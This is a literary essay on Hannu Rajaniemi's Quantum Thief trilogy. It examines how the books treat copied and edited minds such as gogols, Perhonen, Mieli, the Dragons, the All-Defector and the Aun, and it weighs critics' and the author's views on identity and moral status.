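The zoku and the Oortians both dislike copying, for nearly opposite reasons. The zoku cheerfully change their identities to suit whatever game they are playing, and object to the Sobornost's attempt to make minds permanent. The Oortians value being one particular person who lives once and then joins the dead. Mieli's lover Sydän rejected that custom because she wanted to live for ever.

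Neither objection protects a mind from every kind of abuse. Jean expects the zoku's spies to be nice to Mieli and then "peel her mind open like an orange". If readers are right about Perhonen's origin, the Oortians call back their dead to fly their ships. Jean carries what he calls annoyingly persistent copy protection, left over from Joséphine Pellegrini's control of him. Like the lock a publisher puts on software, it protects her interests more than his.

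### Mieli's copies

At the end of the first book, Jean and the Oubliette are in danger, and Mieli needs the pellegrini's permission to save them. In return, she agrees to let the pellegrini make gogols of her. Mieli had earlier threatened to swap Jean for another copy, but now she gives up being the only Mieli to save this one.

She regrets the bargain and, according to Goldschlager, spends much of the second book worrying that she has reduced her value as an individual. She then creates an army of copies of herself, which dies in the book's climactic battle. Goldschlager sees this as a martyrdom that restores her honour.

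Mieli may not deserve the honour. She has earned it if the copies are all her, since she has then died many times for her cause, but if they are separate people, she has sent them to die and survived. Her best defence is that every copy remembers agreeing to the bargain and shares her courage and loyalties, so each would probably have volunteered. That makes them much better off than Deveraux, who agreed to nothing. But Mieli agreed before she could know what her copies would face, and the other party to the bargain often edits her servants.

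### Jean and Matjek

Jean has a similar power over the boy Matjek. When he decides not to wipe the boy's memory of the last few days, he admits that "for once, Mieli was right", so he has learned the principle from someone who once called Jean's mind a loan. He says he won't turn Matjek into "an edited gogol like me" or build him a prison.

The boy had already been in a kind of prison, a virtual beach that, according to TV Tropes, reset his memory every few minutes so that he wouldn't notice he was alone. Restoring him to an earlier version would have erased his memories again, also to spare him an upsetting thought.

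Jean's motives aren't pure. Not long before, he was ready to steal Matjek's soul, and he took the boy along partly because the Dragons would not touch the beach. He lets Matjek believe that Jean is one of his imaginary friends, promises to take him back to the real world, and doesn't mention that his parents died centuries ago. But Matjek is good at asking questions and can question these lies, which he couldn't do if an edit had removed the questions from his mind. He can also misbehave. While Jean is busy elsewhere, the boy works out how to fill their virtual bookshop with snow, then throws a snowball at Jean's head.

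In TV Tropes' account of the ending, Jean keeps to his decision and sacrifices himself to save the child from the All-Defector, a predatory mind from the Dilemma Prison.

### Perhonen among the others

| | Origin | Owner | Copied or edited? | Able to refuse? | Mourned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perhonen** | Probably a dead Oortian whom Mieli called back | Mieli, at least nominally | No sign of either | She argues and disobeys in small things | Yes, by Jean |
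| **Sobornost gogol** | An uploaded human, sometimes stolen | A Founder or a Founder's copies | Both, routinely | Hardly, since the Founders build in obedience | Rarely, since other copies remain |
| **Quiet** | A citizen who has run out of Time | The city, for a term | Moved from body to machine and back, with false memories added | No | Not usually, since families expect a return |
| **Jinn** | A human mind without a body | Nobody, or whoever has caught it | Either can happen after a sale | Yes if free, rarely if bound | Seldom, though Tawaddud loves one |
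| **Matjek** | A copy of Chen at the age of four | Nobody in law, but Jean has control | A copy; the beach reset his memory, but Jean won't edit him | Yes, and he often does | Jean gives his own life to save him |

Perhonen compares well with most of the others, but she also ran gogols of her own. These "intel gogols" presumably died with her. Jean misses them less than he misses her, as he might miss a good set of tools, and he never names any of them or wonders what they were like.

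We don't know where these gogols came from or how much of a person was left in each. They may have been too reduced to mind their work. Even that would leave a moral question, because someone would first have had to cut a human mind down until it had no objections. The job also didn't require a human mind. Jean replaces the gogols with a swarm of programs distantly descended from rats and nematode worms, and once he has decent data, they need only moments to identify the ship that took Mieli. But he uses the programs because they are what he has, and he shows no scruples about gogols.

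The visible difference between Perhonen and the gogols she runs is that nobody has trained her to worship her owners, so she can still complain about them. Being a different kind of mind may not explain her better standing. If she was once a living Oortian, she is an uploaded human like the gogols. The pellegrini, the boy Matjek and Jean are gogols too, yet people obey the pellegrini, look after Matjek and bargain with Jean. If Mieli's people built Perhonen's mind from nothing, she would be different in kind, but nobody in the story gives that as a reason for treating her well.

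The other explanation is that Perhonen is unique and somebody loves her. Uniqueness alone explains little. Deveraux was also the only one of his kind, and that made him worth stealing, while Jean has millions of duplicates and Mieli still makes a terrible sacrifice for him. Affection explains more, because Mieli cares for Perhonen, Jean comes to care for both of them and for Matjek, and in each case someone with power over a mind begins to hold back or take risks for it.

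Affection is unreliable protection. Lindström loved Deveraux, but that didn't stop the pirates. It also extends only to minds that someone has got to know. Perhonen chatted with Jean, teased him and asked about his plans, while her gogols worked out of sight. One of them may have been as lonely as she was when she waited near Neptune, and Jean wouldn't know.

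## Other manufactured minds, and what the author and critics make of them

### The Dragons

The Sobornost has tried to build other kinds of mind, which would reduce its need for human ones. According to TV Tropes, it set out to make intelligence without sapience, meaning machines that could solve problems without being conscious, and also minds that didn't follow the human pattern. The resulting Dragons were so destructive that the Sobornost gave up the research, kept them as terror weapons and now runs everything else on cut-up copies of people. Jean says that Chen made the Dragons, while some readers credit another Founder, the Engineer-of-Souls, who breeds new kinds of mind.

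A machine with no point of view would have been the one worker whom nobody could wrong, but the Sobornost couldn't build one safely.

Fear of the Dragons gives the Sobornost a reason to prefer humanlike minds, but it explains only part of their reliance on gogols. The factions' ban on Dragons, as Gwern describes it, still allows ordinary software like the programs Jean uses to look for Mieli. The ban also doesn't require anyone to make gogols worship their owners, so fear of the Dragons doesn't explain why the Sobornost enslaves them.

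A human mind edited down to a single wish may be about as dangerous as a Dragon. The Archons who run the Dilemma Prison are not Dragons, so readers take them to be edited human minds, like the rest of the Sobornost's technology. They want to turn everything they can reach into more Dilemma Prisons, and in the first book Jean uses one to lock up the secret king of Mars.

Gwern also argues that the Dragons have no moral value. A mind that optimises hard enough for some measure will give up anything the measure leaves out. On this reading, the Dragons have sacrificed every human value in pursuit of power and growth. Gwern compares them to nuclear bombs and suspects that the Sobornost hasn't conquered the solar system partly because it is busy containing the Dragons it has.

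The opening of *The Causal Angel* supports the part about destruction. The Dragons appear as dark gashes in the images of the dying Earth, and Jean zooms past them to look for Mieli. They were forbidden to touch Matjek's beach, so at least one rule seems to bind them. SFcrowsnest's *The Causal Angel by Hannu Rajaniemi (book review)* calls them "conscienceless", which seems fair. But a creature can lack a conscience and still have experiences, and nobody in the chapter talks to a Dragon or wonders what being one is like. The Sobornost abandoned the research because the Dragons were dangerous, which isn't evidence for or against their ability to suffer.

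Rajaniemi also has a plot reason to keep the Dragons blank. Gwern recalls that the editor John Campbell turned down a story by Vernor Vinge about a superhuman mind, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. Vinge later invented laws of physics that rule out such minds where his characters live. Rajaniemi lets them exist but makes them too terrible to use, so the story can stay with minds that readers can follow. A Dragon with opinions would undermine that, so the Dragons' silence is only weak evidence that they have nothing to say.

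### The All-Defector

The All-Defector talks and is charming. In the first chapter of *The Quantum Thief*, it appears to Jean as another Jean in a neighbouring cell, lounging by a swimming pool in mirrored sunglasses with a novel about the gentleman thief Arsène Lupin. It teases him about losing to the warmind and offers to help him make up the points. Jean points a finger at it, says "Boom boom", and cooperates. It shoots him. Too late, Jean remembers the prison legend of the All-Defector, which never cooperates and always appears to its victims as themselves.

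The trick works because trusting a copy of yourself is reasonable. Two exact copies in the same position will make the same choice, so either both hold fire or both shoot, and both prefer the first outcome. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality", and it fails if the other player only looks like you.

In Locus' *Hannu Rajaniemi Posthuman Utopias* (2014), Rajaniemi says that the prison grew out of Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*, a study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One of the most successful strategies in Axelrod's tournaments was tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Someone who always defects can exploit a tit-for-tat player once, but then meets only retaliation. The All-Defector avoids retaliation because its victims don't recognise it.

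It tells Jean that the warmind always plays tit for tat. If that is true, the monster covered in eyes is a better neighbour than the friendly man by the pool. Jean isn't trustworthy either, since a few minutes earlier he was trying to fool the warmind into holding its fire.

By the third book, the All-Defector has absorbed Chen and his copyclan and enslaved the pellegrini, who let it out of prison because she thought she could use it. Its final plan applies the logic of the prison to whole universes. Another universe might rewrite its physics to expand as fast as possible, erasing everything in its way without warning. The All-Defector therefore plans to do this first, since an erased universe can't retaliate in the next round.

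The All-Defector has a will, because it aims to survive and plans for this with great skill. Readers never learn for certain what the All-Defector is, though some say the Archons made it. It understands other minds better than anyone else in the books but cares about none of them, so understanding people, which we might expect of a person, doesn't guarantee any regard for them.

The All-Defector beats people by simulating them closely enough to predict what they will do. It loses when, using one of Chen's planet-sized computers, it models Jean repeatedly until some of the models are so like him that they break out. Reimer (2020), in *Book Review*, saw the solution coming "a mile away" but still thought the character brilliantly conceived. The ending depends on the idea that a good enough model of a person is another person. If so, the All-Defector had been creating people to make predictions,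 and presumably discarding them afterwards.

### The Aun

The Aun, the gods of Sirr, may also have begun as models inside somebody's head. In *Author Interview*, Rajaniemi tells Jewell about Hofstadter's idea that consciousness spreads between people. I build a model of you, you build one of me, and each model contains a model of the other. Rajaniemi calls this "far-out" and says he took it to its logical conclusion to create the body thieves of *The Fractal Prince*. An imaginary friend is a similar model, but of someone who doesn't exist.

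The four Aun are the Chimney Princess, the Green Soldier, the Lightkraken and the Flower Prince. In the councillor Cassar Gomelez's version of their history, they lived for ages as ghosts in human minds, copied from one host to the next, and promised people immortality so that people would remember them. They nearly died out when technology began to offer real immortality, but someone called the Prince of Stories set them free. In *The Causal Angel*, however, Jean calls them the boy Matjek's imaginary friends, "or their distant descendants". TV Tropes treats their origin as unresolved.

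In either version the Aun have wants of their own. When Sirr fell to Earth, they offered to turn one of Cassar's ancestors and his people into stories. The ancestor had a wife and children, and asked instead for protection from the wildcode, the desert's rogue nanotechnology. The Aun agreed, in return for worship and the chance to see the world through human eyes. They taught him the secret names that make protective seals, and the city survived for generations.

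This was a trade more than a kindness. The Aun later claim Jean as one of their own, the missing Flower Prince, but he struggles to say their names in a steady voice. Still, they are much safer company than the All-Defector. Both want to survive, but the Aun depend on being remembered, so other minds must survive too.

### Who made Mieli?

Mieli may be the trilogy's most sympathetic manufactured mind, though sources disagree about whether she was manufactured. According to TV Tropes, Joséphine Pellegrini built her as a machine with some organic parts and programmed her to be a fine warrior, to be loyal and to be able to track Jean down. Gwern also describes her as Pellegrini's creation, "but gifted free will". In another account, Mieli has an Oortian parent called Karhu, and Pellegrini instead created Mieli's lover, Sydän, as bait.

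These accounts can all be true. A Founder who could build a warrior could also build her a lover, and an Oortian family could raise a child someone else had made. The claim about Mieli has slightly better support because two readers of the whole trilogy make it. However, they may not have reached it independently, since Gwern's review links to TV Tropes.

The first chapter of *The Quantum Thief* contains hints but no answer. In prison, Mieli spends her time in a scene with Sydän on Venus, and the pellegrini says it was a mistake "to give you that memory". This sounds as if the pellegrini forged the memory, but Mieli thinks of it as an old one, so the pellegrini may only have chosen a memory Mieli already had. In the third book, Jean can't see why anyone would take so much trouble to hide "one Oortian", so at that point he doesn't seem to suspect that her origin is unusual.

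According to Gwern, Pellegrini had a selfish reason to give Mieli, the servant she made, free will. Everyone in the trilogy is trying to get the Kaminari Jewel, which can rewrite the universe to grant a wish. But the Jewel traces causes, can't be fooled, and rejects anyone whose ideals are unworthy. Pellegrini has no hope of passing this test herself, and if she had written her own wish into Mieli, the Jewel would presumably have traced it back to her. She therefore needed a servant whose wishes didn't come from her. Mieli eventually uses the Jewel to save the zoku of Saturn, which Pellegrini probably didn't intend.

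If TV Tropes is right about the programmed loyalty, Mieli is only partly free, but she worries about right and wrong, regrets her bargains and changes her mind. A reviewer in Strange Horizons found her the most empathetic character in the first book and called her independent and principled, even while she serves a goddess against her inclinations. If Pellegrini built her, readers sympathised with a manufactured mind before they knew she was one.

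A mind that began free, whether born or built, can still lose its freedom later. The zoku, who had no part in making Mieli, also threaten her freedom. SFcrowsnest quotes Jean's fear that she will do well among them and that their jewels will leave her "a shell of herself".

### Is a mind what it wants?

Gwern's review offers a general theory of identity in the trilogy. It begins with the security problem of how the Sobornost's rulers can tell whether a copy asking to be let in is really one of them. A password proves nothing, since a thief could have extracted it from a ruler's memory, and thieves can also copy or steal cryptographic keys.

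On Gwern's reading, the Founders' codes are used to check what a visitor wants. Each is made from the memory that fixed a Founder's deepest wish. Sumanguru's contains blood, fire, electricity and screaming children, because he wants enemies to destroy. Chen remembers livestreaming his father's assassination, and wants to abolish death. Pellegrini's code is her last thought as she was uploaded, a wish that Jean would come back to her. Jean's own password is the memory of a poor boy in a desert jail who is sure that "there is always a way out." A copy that still wants what the original wanted can be trusted as the original. Reimer likewise describes these passwords as unchanging states of mind that form a person's core and stay the same across copies.

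The drawback is that nobody who relies on such a code can risk changing. Pellegrini must keep chasing Jean forever, and he must keep stealing and escaping. Gwern considers this the real prison of the trilogy.

Rajaniemi largely agrees. In a March post, Rajaniemi (2024) wrote that Gwern "perfectly nails the emotional core of the trilogy", and told another reader that thinking about identity and purpose was "exactly the point". These comments strongly support the argument about wants and the trap of being oneself, but we can't tell from them whether he also agrees with a footnote about the moral value of Dragons.

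The theory explains well how copies recognise each other, but less well how they get on. TV Tropes reports that some Founders are at war with their own copies, which makes sense, since two pellegrinis who both want Jean back are rivals. Copies can also grow different. The secret king of Mars is another version of Jean, but he keeps a whole city in a kind of prison, while Jean spends his life breaking out of prisons. Either the two no longer share a deepest wish, or much about them doesn't depend on it.

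The theory also doesn't tell us who deserves protection. Sumanguru's love of slaughter makes him easy to identify, but it gives nobody a reason to protect him. The All-Defector has a clearer and more constant wish than anyone, and the Dragons, as Gwern describes them, also want something. If every copy with the same wish is the same person, the Founders could argue that deleting the spares harms nobody. A gogol whose owners had edited away its deepest wish would lose its identity under the theory, but it could still be miserable.

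Gwern's review doesn't mention Perhonen, and the theory fits her badly. Her deepest wish is probably for Mieli to be safe. Jean takes on that wish when he makes his promise, but he doesn't become Perhonen. She is recognisable partly by her liking for war and gossip, which has little to do with Mieli's safety. She also doesn't need a Founder code, because there seems to be only one of her.

### Rajaniemi on Lupin and the trap of identity

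Rajaniemi modelled Jean on Arsène Lupin, the hero of Maurice Leblanc's stories, which he discovered in his home town's library when he was between eight and ten. He told Locus that "Arsène Lupin" is not the thief's real name. Lupin goes through more than a hundred aliases, and at one point runs the police unit that is investigating him. He isn't a psychopath, but he hurts the people close to him, tries to reform and always goes back to being Lupin. In remarks from 2010 that Gwern quotes, Rajaniemi said Lupin is "imprisoned by some higher order of rules, rules of identity". He wondered whether such a man could change at heart in a future where people can switch bodies and edit their memories.

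According to TV Tropes, an earlier and more ruthless Jean arranged his own imprisonment and wiped his memory, hoping that the Dilemma Prison would make him good enough to use the Jewel. The plan works too well, because the new Jean is horrified to learn that he and Pellegrini caused the Collapse and refuses to carry out the rest of his old self's scheme.

Jean becomes a better man partly because his jailers kept making small random changes to his brain, which is awkward because he later refuses to edit a child, Matjek. The difference is that Jean chose to be changed and Matjek would not have, but the new Jean disowns the man who made that choice. He also hasn't changed completely. At the start of *The Causal Angel* he is uncertain and afraid until he thinks of a way to steal Mieli back, and then he writes, "I feel like myself again."

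Rajaniemi told Jewell that the first book is about how memories shape us, the second is about the stories we tell ourselves, and the third would be about games, in which we have some freedom to choose who we are. In another interview, which SFcrowsnest quotes, he says players soon become so absorbed that making a forbidden move is "almost physically difficult". Something similar happens to the zoku, who choose their games and then can't easily stop playing.

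He says much less about artificial minds in these interviews, and doesn't discuss Perhonen. SciFiNow's *Hannu Rajaniemi*, an interview about the first novel, calls the Sobornost a "Stalinist transhuman upload collective", but the phrase isn't part of a quotation from him and may be the magazine's own. The pellegrini's claim that all Mieli's copies are Mieli isn't necessarily the author's opinion either. If memories shape who we are, as he told Jewell, two copies should start to become different people once their memories differ.
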